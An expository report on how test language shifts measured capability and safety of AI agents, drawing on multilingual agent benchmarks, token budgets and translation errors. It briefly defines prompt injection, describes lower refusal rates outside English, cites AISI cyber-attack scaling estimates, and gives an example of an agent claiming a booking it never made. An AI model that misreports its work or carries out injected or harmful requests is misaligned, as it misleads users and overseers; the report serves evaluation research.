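# How the language of a test affects measurements of AI agents' capability and safety

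## How AI agents are tested and where language enters the test

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line. While a chatbot answers a question about train times, an agent looks up the trains, buys the ticket and puts the trip in the calendar. Developers and outside researchers test what agents can do and whether they will refuse to do harm, mostly in English. Many people who use agents, and some who misuse them, write in other languages. Whether an English score is a good guide to how an agent will behave for these people depends on how the test works.

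### What happens in an agent test

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone with twelve apps, including email, chats, contacts, a calendar and shopping, and 101 tools for operating them. Each copy of the phone belongs to an invented person and holds 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of that person's messages and appointments. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one.

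The agent receives a task, such as adding one year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger. It writes one tool call, the software runs the call and returns the result, and the agent chooses its next call. This continues until the grader returns a verdict, time runs out, or the agent has taken 200 steps. The run also ends, and counts as a failure, if the accumulated text exceeds the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

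The grader counts only actions that change something, so an agent can open any number of emails without affecting the result. It compares the counted actions with a list that human annotators wrote beforehand. Code can check whether the agent edited the right calendar entry. Checking whether an email makes the right point is harder, so the grader uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

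Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The guide also notes that a score measures the model together with its harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its calls. In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated part of Gaia2 into ten languages and ran seven models on it. One model, Kimi 2.6, scored near zero in the harness the others used, so they had to give it a different one.

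Token limits on a run also affect some languages more than others. In *BabelArena*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks in 23 languages. In low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models (such as Khmer, Lao and Tamil), agents on one set of tasks consumed 1.69 to 2.06 times as many input tokens as in English, in about the same number of turns. A fixed token budget is therefore tighter in Khmer than in English. Limits can also affect high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text. Caciolai and colleagues found that the standard context window cut off up to 20% of runs in Chinese and up to 34% in Japanese. In Hindi, it cut off up to 44%. They used a larger window to rescore the runs that had failed only for this reason, which would otherwise have looked like failures of skill.

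### What the scores mean

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do when it tries, while a safety evaluation tests whether it declines or avoids harmful actions. A refusal is a failure in a capability evaluation but usually a success in a safety evaluation, so the two kinds of score should be interpreted separately. *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of test, with 405 performance tasks and 400 security tasks. The harm in a safety evaluation may start with the user, who then plays a threat actor (a person or group that tries to use the system to cause harm). It may also start with a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in an email or web page that the agent reads, meant to make it act against its own user.

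An invented example illustrates the usual measures. A tester runs an agent three times on each of ten harmless office tasks in English, then does the same in Thai. The tester also makes twenty harmful requests, once in each language.

| Invented result | English | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in all three runs | 6 | 3 |
| Tasks solved in exactly one run | 2 | 4 |
| Tasks never solved | 2 | 3 |
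| Harmful requests declined | 15 | 10 |
| Harmful requests carried out | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful requests attempted but bungled | 2 | 7 |

Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k independent runs. Here pass@3 is 80% in English and 70% in Thai. Pass@1, the average success rate of a single run, is 67% in English (20 of 30 runs) and 43% in Thai (13 of 30). The cross-lingual gap is the English score minus the score on the same tasks in the other language, in percentage points. It is 10 points by pass@3, 23 by pass@1, and 30 if a task counts as solved only when all three runs succeed. The agent can solve most of the tasks in Thai, but not reliably.

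The gap for real agents also changes with how repeated runs are scored. For Claude Opus 4.7, Caciolai and colleagues measured a gap of 14.0 points at pass@1 (success in a single run), 9.1 at pass@3 (at least one success in three runs), and 17.5 when all three runs had to succeed. Pass@3 is relevant when a user can retry the task, but pass@1 is more relevant to a customer whose refund the agent is handling.

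The refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines, falls from 75% in English to 50% in Thai. The attack success rate, the share of harmful attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted, is 15% in both languages. In Thai, the agent is more willing to comply but less able to complete the task, and the two effects cancel out. Reporting only one of these rates would therefore be misleading. A more capable model that was equally willing would have a higher attack success rate in Thai than in English.

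### Where language enters

In one harmless task, Sari, an office worker in Jakarta, asks her agent to move Thursday's budget meeting to the time a supplier proposed by email and to tell everyone invited. A tester could build an Indonesian version of this task in quite different ways, two of which are below.

| Place | What it holds here | Only the request translated | Whole office translated |
|---|---|---|---|
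| System instructions | Standing rules, such as "never delete an event without asking" | English | Indonesian |
| User's request | Sari's message | Indonesian | Indonesian |
| Tool descriptions | What the calendar tool does and what it needs | English | Indonesian |
| Environment | The supplier's email, the calendar entries | English | Indonesian |
| Reasoning | The agent's working between steps | Up to the model | Up to the model |
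| Output | The message to the invitees | Often up to the model | Indonesian expected |
| Grader's instructions | "The message must give the new time" | English | Indonesian |

Hofman and colleagues translated only the request. They argue that many people already use agents this way, typing in their own language into a system whose tools and documents are in English. The evidence and the correct answers also stay the same in every language. Caciolai and colleagues translated the text in the environment and the judge's instructions as well. Kuang and colleagues also translated the tool descriptions, but left tool names, identifiers and dates unchanged because the software would otherwise stop working, so no Indonesian test is entirely in Indonesian.

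*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) changed the language of a customer-service test in stages, using Mandarin and four Southeast Asian languages. Average single-run success was 0.62 in English. It was 0.61 when only the conversation changed language, 0.55 when only the tool descriptions did, and 0.51 when the conversation, tools, company policies and database all did. The 0.55 comes from two models and the other figures from three, so it is hard to compare with the rest. The comparison between the English version and the one with all four parts changed is sounder, and it suggests that a test that translated only the conversation would have missed most of the drop in success.

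Removing an agent's need to switch between languages does not always improve its accuracy. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) reports an experiment that gave research agents the documents containing the answer, in the target language. Putting the instructions and question into that language too lowered accuracy by a further 5.9 points for the smaller of two models and 5.4 for the larger.

An all-English test can't produce errors that arise when the user and the software use different languages. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes agents that understand the request and pick the right tool, then fill in a value in the user's language where the software accepts only English. For example, Sari's agent would enter "Kamis" in a field that requires "Thursday".

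In customer-service tests, language also enters through the simulated customer, which is played by another language model. Nguyen and colleagues report that this simulated customer's rate of critical errors was 21% in English and between 23% and 31% in the fully translated setting, depending on the language. An agent's score may therefore drop partly because the simulated customer makes more errors.

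Unlike in the other places where language enters the test, the tester can only instruct the model on which language to use in its reasoning and output, and the model may not comply. In runs where an agent had slipped out of the target language, Kuang and colleagues found that 91.2% of the switches were to English. Many were short remarks before a tool call, like "Let me check the weather now".

The best evidence that the language of reasoning matters separately from the language of the prompt comes from outside agent testing. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 advise the winning side in a war game, where a nuclear strike was unnecessary. Each combination of prompt and reasoning language had thirty runs. When the prompt was in English, the model chose to launch in 93% of runs if told to reason in English and 37% if told to reason in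 Japanese. When the prompt was in Japanese, it launched in 80% of runs if told to reason in English and 7% if told to reason in Japanese. The difference between 93% and 80% could be due to chance.

These are single decisions without tools, and the instruction about how to reason had a large effect. Without it, the English launch rate was 40%, so the size of the effect can't be assumed to hold for agents. The experiment does show that "the prompt was in English" is an incomplete description of a test. To describe tests more completely, *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a larger experiment, separates the languages of the task, the visible reasoning and the answer. It also cautions against equating visible reasoning with the model's internal processing.

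### Language mismatch and the paired comparison

Language mismatch is a difference between the language in which a system is tested and the language of the use being assessed. An all-English test is mismatched if Sari will use the agent in Indonesian. Translating only the request leaves a partial mismatch if her colleagues and suppliers also write in Indonesian. If her head office sends everything in English, a fully translated test is mismatched. A mismatch may raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, so its effect has to be measured.

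Measuring the effect of language requires a paired comparison, in which the same model does the same task and only the language changes. Suppose an agent solves 60% of one set of tasks in English and 50% of a different set in Thai. The Thai tasks may be harder. If the Thai score also comes from a different model or harness, either of those could explain the gap too. Hofman and colleagues therefore held the agent, its tools, its prompts and the underlying model fixed within each set of tasks and varied only the language of the input. They ran every language three times because an agent's results vary between runs even when nothing has changed.

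Pairing also helps with the statistics. Caciolai and colleagues used the McNemar test, which sets aside every task on which the two languages agree. Let *b* be the number of tasks the agent solves only in English, and *c* the number it solves only in the other language. The basic form of the test computes

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 would turn up less than one time in twenty if language made no difference. Say the agent solves 60 of 100 tasks in English and 50 of the same 100 in Thai. If it lost ten tasks and gained none, the value is 100/10 = 10, which is strong evidence of an effect. If it lost thirty and gained twenty, the value is 100/50 = 2, which is weak. The two headline scores are identical in both cases, and only the task-by-task record tells them apart.

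Pairing cannot guarantee that only the language changed. The translator may have altered the task, and Kuang and colleagues note that LLM judges vary in accuracy and strictness between languages. An American errand translated into Thai also still involves American institutions, places and people. Transcreation replaces these with local equivalents while keeping the intent, which makes the task more like something a Thai user would ask for. But it changes more than the language, so a difference in results may not be due to language alone.

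### How much of the research is in English

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024, drawn from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology. Among the 2024 papers, 118 dealt only with English and 35 with any other language. Chinese appeared about a tenth as often as English, although it has plenty of text and researchers. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% did not name the language they studied.

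The reviewers found papers by searching abstracts for "safe" and "safety", so they would miss a paper on toxic output that used neither word. They also had to discard 28% of the results as off-topic. The review covers one family of conferences and counts publications, not the tests that companies run on their own models. It also stops before most of the multilingual agent tests existed. Kuang and colleagues list six besides their own, covering between 4 and 12 languages each.

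Outsiders can see less of the testing that companies do, but what they can see doesn't look much better. According to Caciolai and colleagues, when the leading systems are tested in multiple languages at all, the tests are mostly single questions with single answers. They found no multilingual performance results in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the document that describes the model and its tests.

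## How task performance changes outside English

AI agents usually complete fewer tasks in other languages than in English, but the gap varies widely. It can be close to zero for mathematics and programming, where much of the text is formulas or code. On everyday phone tasks, one small model scored 18 percentage points lower than in English. The most detailed evidence comes from MAPS and OmnilingualGAIA2, which gave agents the same tasks in English and in ten or eleven other languages.

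### Translated requests in an English environment

Hofman and colleagues built MAPS from four existing English benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Three measure capability. GAIA has 165 research tasks, such as finding the surname of a horse vet mentioned in the exercises of an online chemistry textbook. SWE-Bench has 100 bug reports from public Python projects, and MATH has 140 hard high-school problems. The fourth benchmark has 400 tasks that test security. They translated all 805 tasks into Arabic, Chinese, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, which makes 9,660 versions including the English ones.

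Agents built for one kind of work often fail at another, so each benchmark had its own agent. OpenDeepResearch answered the GAIA questions using OpenAI's o1 model, SWE-agent ran on GPT-4.1, and MathChat ran on GPT-4. Only the user's request changed language, while the files, code and tools stayed in English. The researchers later repeated everything with a single newer model, GPT-5-mini, to check whether using different models had caused the differences between benchmarks.

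| Benchmark | English score, original models | Average loss in points | English score, GPT-5-mini | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.4% | 11.6 | 55.3% | 9.1 |
| SWE-Bench | 31.0% | 1.3 | 32% | 0.3 |
| MATH | 51.4% | 0.1 | 82% | 0.9 |

The paper calls these losses relative, but they are differences in percentage points. The loss on GAIA is too large to be chance variation between runs. The worst of the three English runs scored 44.5%, while the best run in any of the ten other languages with run-by-run scores, which was in Russian, scored 42.7%.

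The paper's overall figure for MATH, a loss of 0.1 points, looks too small, because the scores it lists for individual languages average 2 to 3 points below English. Those scores also vary widely. Korean was 9.5 points below English, Hindi 7.4 and Japanese 7.1, while Spanish was 2.2 points above. The average therefore doesn't show that language makes no difference to performance in mathematics.

Hofman and colleagues attribute the differences in performance loss between benchmarks to how much of the prompt is translated. A GAIA question is nearly all prose, so translation changes almost every word, while the equations in a mathematics problem and the code in a bug report stay the same. Across the four benchmarks, the loss tended to rise with the share of translated text. But four data points can't show that this share is the cause, because the benchmarks also require different skills.

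Running the same agent on two benchmarks is a better check. Outside English, OpenDeepResearch lost about 12 points on GAIA but only a little over 1 point on MATH, based on its scores in each language. The agent and the model were the same, so something about the tasks must account for the difference. One plausible explanation is the amount of ordinary prose they contain. Testing this directly would require varying the amount of prose within one set of tasks.

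The rerun with GPT-5-mini supports the same conclusion. The model was much better at mathematics and somewhat better at research, but the problem remained, with the same pattern across benchmarks. The paper reports a GAIA loss of 10 points in this rerun, but the scores it lists for each language give 9.1.

Translating the requests back into English recovered about half of the accuracy lost on GAIA. When software translated every question before the agent saw it, average accuracy outside English rose from 35.8% to 42%. Letting the agent decide whether and how to translate raised it to 40.9%. Accuracy in Arabic rose from 31% to 42%, and in Portuguese it reached 46.8%, nearly the English score, but in Japanese it rose only from 36% to 37.6%. Each question had by then been translated twice and could have lost detail either time, so the remaining gap may have little to do with the agent. Anyone,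 including a threat actor, could easily add this translation step.

Some failures begin with the agent's first plan. Hofman and colleagues took the tasks that an agent solved in English but failed in every other language, and measured how close in meaning each opening plan was to the English instruction. The English plan was closer in 85.7% of cases for the GAIA agent, but in only 25% for SWE-agent. Because the researchers selected tasks that failed outside English, the 85.7% isn't surprising by itself. They selected tasks for both agents in the same way, so the difference between the agents is more informative. In one GAIA example, the agent working in English extracted raw figures and calculated a percentage. In Hindi, it looked for a stated percentage, which the text didn't contain.

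### When the environment changes language too

MAPS leaves open what happens when the user's emails, contacts and calendar are also in another language. Caciolai and colleagues tested this with OmnilingualGAIA2, which runs on Gaia2's simulated phone. Their version has 640 tasks in each language, divided equally among four kinds:

- Search tasks ask the agent to find something out.
- Execution tasks ask it to make a series of changes.
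- Adaptability tasks require it to adjust when circumstances change partway through.
- Ambiguity tasks contain an unclear or contradictory request, which the agent should notice and ask about.

The ten languages besides English were Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. The table gives pass@3 (success in at least one of three runs).

| Model | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap in points | Share of English score lost |
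|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 | 14% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 | 14% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 | 19% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 | 33% |

Every model did worse outside English, though Caciolai and colleagues attribute about a third of Claude's drop to translation errors rather than to the model itself. A model's English score also didn't predict how much its performance would drop in other languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 27B tied in English, but Gemini was 3 points ahead in the other languages. Kimi led Gemini by 4 points in English but by less than 1 point in the other languages.

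Claude's gap in this table is small partly because of the measure used. With a single attempt, its gap was 14.0 points, compared with 7.7 for Gemini.

The averages also hide large differences between languages. Across the four kinds of task, Claude's average success rate was 79.4% in Spanish and 69.5% in Japanese. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B succeeded half as often in Hindi as in English. Across the seven models, performance fell most in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. None of the three uses the Latin alphabet, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Claude did no better in German or Italian than in Chinese. Nor can a shortage of training text, since Chinese and Japanese have plenty.

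Outside English, Claude's scores fell by 12.6 points on search tasks, 11.9 on ambiguity and 9.3 on execution, but only 2.6 on adaptability. Averaged over the ten languages, search was the easiest kind of task for every model and ambiguity the hardest, as in English.

### What changes during a run

Caciolai and colleagues examined the runs of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi more closely. In languages other than English, all three models used a slightly larger share of their tool calls to look things up and a slightly smaller share to make changes. The share of calls that changed something fell from 32.1% to 29.9% for Claude, from 30.5% to 28.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 29.3% to 28.0% for Kimi. Much of the extra lookups consisted of searching and listing products.

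The change in total calls outside English varied by model. GPT-5.4 made 21.6% more calls, with the largest increases in Hindi (41%) and Spanish (37%). The extra calls don't explain its loss of accuracy, because it made 4.8 more calls than in English on tasks where it lost accuracy and 6.5 more on tasks where its accuracy held steady. Claude made 11 fewer calls than in English on the tasks where it lost accuracy, which suggests that it often stopped too early.

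Agents also reach the same goal with different tools in different languages. Caciolai and colleagues compared the mix of tools an agent used in English with the mix it used in another language, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Claude's difference was 0.010 over all tasks together but averaged 0.087 when measured task by task, because shifts in opposite directions on different tasks cancelled out in the total. Some of the larger figure is probably chance, since an agent that repeats a task in English won't use exactly the same tools either.

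*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of how consistently agents act across languages, measured how much agreement would arise by chance and still found that agents took different actions in different languages, even when they gave the same answer. The share of actions that stayed the same across languages was similar for four leading systems, but consistency broke down in models with fewer than roughly ten billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The study also warns that many apparent failures are measurement errors. In one case, a faulty text-matching rule had cut a competent model's measured accuracy by a factor of 26.

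To find out why runs failed, Caciolai and colleagues recorded the first check that each one failed. The table shows how much more often each type of failure occurred outside English, in percentage points of all runs.

| First failed check | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of tool calls | +10.6 | +5.3 | +5.7 |
| Inadequate message or reply | +6.2 | +3.4 | +3.5 |
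| Wrong quantity | +0.04 | −0.33 | +0.06 |
| Wrong category or set of items | +0.08 | +0.05 | −0.12 |

Nearly all of the extra failures involved the wrong number of actions or a poor reply. In one task, the agent had to save 13 apartments, work out their average price and email a broker. Claude succeeded in all three English runs but only one of the three Spanish runs. In one failed Spanish run, it didn't save the apartments, even though it had mentioned this step in its reasoning. Some of the failures for the wrong number of actions are less serious, because the grader also fails an agent that makes a mistake and then corrects it.

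Numerical errors hardly increased, so the agents seem to have counted and calculated about as well as in English. However, the table may undercount these errors, because it lists a run that fails on the number of tool calls only under that failure, even if the run also contains a numerical error.

Names cause a separate problem when the same person or place appears in two scripts. Suppose a Japanese user asks for the phone number of 田中, but the contact list has the entry as "Tanaka". An agent that searches only for the Japanese characters will find nothing. Caciolai and colleagues looked at 939 of Claude's tasks in Chinese, Hindi and Japanese and found 88 failures related to scripts. In 35, the agent was entirely at fault, and in the other 53 it mishandled inconsistent spellings in the phone's data. Its reasoning often included both forms of the name, but it searched for only one.

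The researchers estimate that this mistake lowered Claude's pass@3 by about 2 points in these languages, which is about half of the gap between them and Latin-alphabet languages. Searching again with the other spelling would be an easy fix. Real contact lists and databases probably contain at least as many mixed spellings as the test did.

### Larger models and more reasoning

Caciolai and colleagues tested whether the gap closes as models grow, using four models from the Qwen 3.5 family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The fourth has 27 billion parameters and uses all of them for each token. The scores are average success in a single run.

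| Total parameters | Parameters used per token | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap in points | Share of English score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 17.8% | 9.7% | 8.1 | 45% |
| 122 billion | 10 billion | 19.7% | 12.2% | 7.5 | 38% |
| 27 billion | 27 billion | 27.5% | 17.1% | 10.4 | 38% |
| 397 billion | 17 billion | 31.6% | 18.8% | 12.7 | 40% |

Measured in points, the gap was widest for the largest model. These figures support Caciolai and colleagues' conclusion that the gap does not close with scale. They are weaker evidence that scale makes the problem worse, because a model that solves 32% of tasks in English has more points to lose than one that solves 18%. As a share of the English score, the loss was about the same for the three better models and somewhat higher for the weakest, the 35-billion-parameter model.

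The 397-billion-parameter model was still more useful than the 35-billion one in every language, and outside English it solved about twice as many tasks. That increase matters more than the gap to someone who wants to know what a Turkish user can achieve. But total size was a poor guide to usefulness. The 27-billion model, which uses all its parameters for every token, beat the 35-billion and 122-billion models in every language.

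Giving a model more time to think did little to narrow the gap between English and other languages. Caciolai and colleagues reran Claude Opus 4.7 in English, Italian, Japanese and Turkish at two high settings for reasoning effort. The average gap in pass@3 was 9.2 points at the lower setting and 7.8 at the higher. The gap disappeared on adaptability tasks but was still 18.9 points on execution tasks in Japanese, so insufficient thinking can't be the main cause there. A similar rerun of the largest Qwen 3.5 model did not improve its scores.

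### Chinese models also did best in English

In OmnilingualGAIA2, the models from Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, scored higher in English than in Chinese. Both companies are Chinese, and their models presumably learn from a great deal of Chinese text, so an evaluator might worry that testing them only in English would miss abilities they show only in Chinese. The table gives pass@3, averaged over the four kinds of task.

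| Model | English | Chinese | Average of ten non-English languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.1% | 38.2% |

All three models did best in English, and none did noticeably better in Chinese than in the other languages. The largest Qwen 3.5 model solved 31.6% of tasks in English and 16.2% in Chinese. On this evidence, an English-only test does not understate what these models can do, but it overstates how well they perform in Chinese, by 11 to 18 points.

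The tasks were first written in English, however, and the Chinese versions contain translation errors. A set of tasks written in Chinese, about Chinese apps and institutions, might give a different result. The translated tasks are also harmless, so the scores cannot show whether an English test finds everything a Chinese model is willing to do.

### Workflows that mix languages

Many workplaces use several languages at once. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 67 multilingual workflows for *PolyWorkBench*, covering commerce, law, manufacturing, translation work and research. On average, each has 3.4 input files in 2.3 languages. An agent might get instructions in Korean, machine logs in Chinese and a procedure manual in English, and have to write a report in the language the task specifies. Scores range from 0 to 1, with partial credit for each requirement that the finished files meet.

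Li and colleagues ran eight models in four harnesses. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, scored 0.923, while the same model scored 0.698 in Codex. Changing only the harness therefore made a difference of 22.5 points, which is larger than any of the average language gaps in OmnilingualGAIA2. Each score comes from the combination's best complete run, so it is higher than an average over runs would be.

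The researchers describe two kinds of language error. In a comprehension error, the agent misreads a name or figure in the source document and never recovers. This was the main problem for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B in Codex, which averaged 0.394 on Russian tasks. In a coordination error, the agent understands the source, but its output drifts from it over many steps. Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw had no trouble reading Spanish but scored only 0.227 on the Spanish tasks because of coordination errors, which a reading comprehension test would not have revealed.

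PolyWorkBench can't show how large the effect of language is, because each workflow exists in only one version. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code scored 0.973 on French tasks, 0.972 on Chinese ones and 0.915 on English ones, but the French tasks may be easier. The numbers of tasks are also small, and at least six combinations of model and harness have the same German score.

The paper claims that agents do substantially worse in multilingual workflows than in monolingual ones. Supporting that claim would require a comparison with the same workflows with all the files in one language. Besides language, the hardest tasks also had in common that they involved converting currencies, reconciling figures or filling in strict spreadsheet formats, where one error could ruin the whole file. The task that the most agents failed was a pricing exercise labelled as English.

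### Newer models and languages with less training text

Kuang and colleagues published results for a newer set of models in September 2026. Their BabelArena has 699 tasks, including travel planning, shopping and customer service, and it covers eight low-resource languages that neither MAPS nor OmnilingualGAIA2 includes. The table gives average success in a single run for each group of languages.

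| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Drop from high to low, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2% | 48.0% | 44.7% | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 42.4% | 36.4% | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8% | 42.9% | 40.1% | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 43.9% | 36.8% | 8.5 |

The drops are not comparable to the gaps in OmnilingualGAIA2, although they look smaller. The high-resource group consists of English and six other languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. If the models did better in English than in those six, the gap between English and the low-resource languages is larger than the gap shown in the table. Translation quality was also somewhat lower in the low-resource group.

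All five newer models still did worse in the medium-resource group than in the high-resource group, and worse again in the low-resource group. For GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini, most of the drop came between the medium-resource and low-resource languages. A test of these two models in Korean, Indonesian or Hindi would therefore have overstated their performance in Khmer or Burmese.

Kuang and colleagues also had a language model classify 1,600 failed runs in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. Failures in English and Chinese were similar, and the agent usually reached a wrong result. In Thai and Tamil, a larger share of failures involved the agent misusing tools or getting stuck in a loop. Only 3% to 5% of each model's failures were easily recognizable as language errors, such as entering a value in the wrong language.

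### Token budgets

A limit on tokens can make an agent look less capable in some languages than it is. Models split text into tokens in a way that suits common languages, so the same sentence may take many more tokens in Tamil than in English. Kuang and colleagues counted the tokens in the fixed part of each prompt, which has the same content in every language. This part took 1.89 to 2.51 times as many tokens in low-resource languages as in English, depending on the model, and 1.14 to 1.31 times as many in the other high-resource languages.

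Agents can also take more steps when working outside English. In BabelArena's shopping tasks, they made 1.31 to 1.80 times as many tool calls in low-resource languages as in English. Kuang and colleagues suggest that the agents kept rephrasing their searches because they had trouble matching the wording of the product catalogue. On another set of tasks, the number of calls barely changed.

If a task uses twice as many tokens in one language as in English, a limit of one million tokens allows only as much work as 500,000 would in English. In OmnilingualGAIA2, Caciolai and colleagues first gave the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a context window of 131,000 tokens. This limit cut short many runs in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi (up to 44% in Hindi), and they later rescored the affected runs with a larger window.

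The same issue matters for tests of dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the company Irregular to study the effect of token limits in cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do. A fixed budget runs out first on the longest tasks, which are often the most important for judging risk. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break into one simulated network, The Last Ones, and no model AISI tested could complete it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

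A second AISI study can be used to estimate how much progress an agent might lose when working in a language that needs more tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used during the run, with no sign of levelling off, so each tenfold increase in computing power added about the same amount of progress. If a language doubles the number of tokens needed, the agent in effect has half the computing power and would lose log₁₀ 2, or about 30%, of the progress that a tenfold increase brings.

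This calculation combines separate findings and probably gives an upper limit. In a cyberattack, much of the text is commands, code and program output, which stay the same whatever language the user writes in. An agent that also reasons in English would use extra tokens only for the user's instructions and its replies. The penalty would be larger for a task like fraud, where the agent has to read and write long messages in the victim's language.

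The fair budget depends on the purpose of the test. To find out whether a model can complete a task, an evaluator should raise the limit until it no longer cuts runs short in any language. To find out what a user can achieve for $100, the evaluator should keep the same limit for every language, because tokens cost the same in all of them and a Tamil speaker gets less work done for the same money.

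## Errors introduced by translating the test

An agent may score lower in Spanish than in English because the translation introduced errors into the task. Such errors occur even in simple question sets. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (*Mind the Gap... or Not?*, 2025) rechecked 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. One English problem asked how many girls were not in the girl scouts, while the German version asked how many were. GPT-5 at first scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English. After the researchers corrected the questions and the software that extracts numbers from the answers, the gap was 1.2 points.

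That improvement may be somewhat overstated. The researchers retranslated questions that most strong models had failed and revised them until models could solve them. This removes bad translations, but it could also remove a few questions that were simply hard for the models in French.

### Why agent tasks are harder to translate

Unlike a translated mathematics problem, a translated agent task has to keep working as software as well as keep its meaning. Suppose a tester translates a user's request and her calendar separately. "Rapat anggaran" and "pertemuan anggaran" are both reasonable Indonesian for "budget meeting", but if the request uses one and the calendar uses the other, an agent that searches for the exact phrase will find nothing. The grader's expected answer also has to match the translated wording, or the grader will reject correct work.

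The number of parts a translator must keep consistent depends on the test. Hugging Face's announcement *Gaia2 and ARE* describes the original GAIA as read-only, whereas agents in Gaia2 also make changes. A translator of GAIA mainly has to keep the question and answer consistent, but in Gaia2 the contacts, emails, calendar entries and expected actions must all agree too.

Kuang and colleagues sort the text in a test into three groups. The translator leaves tool names, identifiers and dates unchanged. For each city name, product name, weekday and term the grader looks for, the translator chooses one translation and uses it everywhere. The translator can translate instructions and descriptions freely. To see how much this helps, Kuang and colleagues translated 40 tasks into Chinese in three ways.

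| Method | Tasks with broken references | Tasks where the tools or grader behaved differently | Tokens used, relative to the first method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each piece of text translated separately | 20% | 5% | 1.00 |
| Shared terms translated once and reused | 7.5% | 2.5% | 1.78 |
| Shared terms, automated checks and human review | 2.5% | 0% | 3.35 |

These percentages are rough because there were only 40 tasks, so 20% is eight tasks and 2.5% is one. Still, translating each piece of text separately broke a fifth of the tasks, even in a language that translation models handle well.

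### How OmnilingualGAIA2 handles translation

Caciolai and colleagues translated Gaia2 in three stages, leaving identifiers and timestamps unchanged:

1. Google's Gemma 4 31B model translated the contents of each invented person's phone, app by app.
2. A language model listed the names and phrases that appear in more than one place and gave each a single translation, producing a term table.
3. Gemma translated the requests and the expected actions using this table, and a final check replaced any English that remained.

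Nobody corrected the full set by hand. The researchers tried having a second model review the translations, but it changed fewer than 9% of the text fields, almost always for style, so they dropped this step.

The choice of translator mattered more. When the researchers retranslated the tasks with Qwen 3.6 27B, which had produced worse translations in every language, the Gemma agent's single-run success rate fell by 4.1 points and the Qwen agent's by 3.8. The agents had not changed, so a weaker translator alone can add about 4 points to a cross-lingual gap.

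Caciolai and colleagues divide translation defects into four classes, according to where the error is.

| Location of the error | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected actions or answer | The grader expects a translated phrase where the original should have stayed |
| Contents of the phone | Chinese property listings label condominiums inconsistently, so the agent can't filter for them |
| User's request | The "titles" of events become job titles |
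| Links between parts, including names in different scripts | Almost none found |

The job-title error comes from a task about events whose titles begin with "Research". The translator translated "titles" with words for a person's position at work ("cargos" in Spanish, 职位 in Chinese and 役職 in Japanese). Claude Opus 4.7 followed the translated request, filtered by job title and found nothing. It solved the task in all three English runs, but in none of the three runs in Spanish, Chinese or Japanese. The term table was little help because "titles" is an ordinary word with two meanings.

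The Indonesian version had a similar error, using "gelar" (a title a person holds) instead of "judul" (the title of an event). Claude inferred the intended meaning and succeeded in all three runs. The damage from a translation error therefore depends partly on how well the agent can infer the original meaning.

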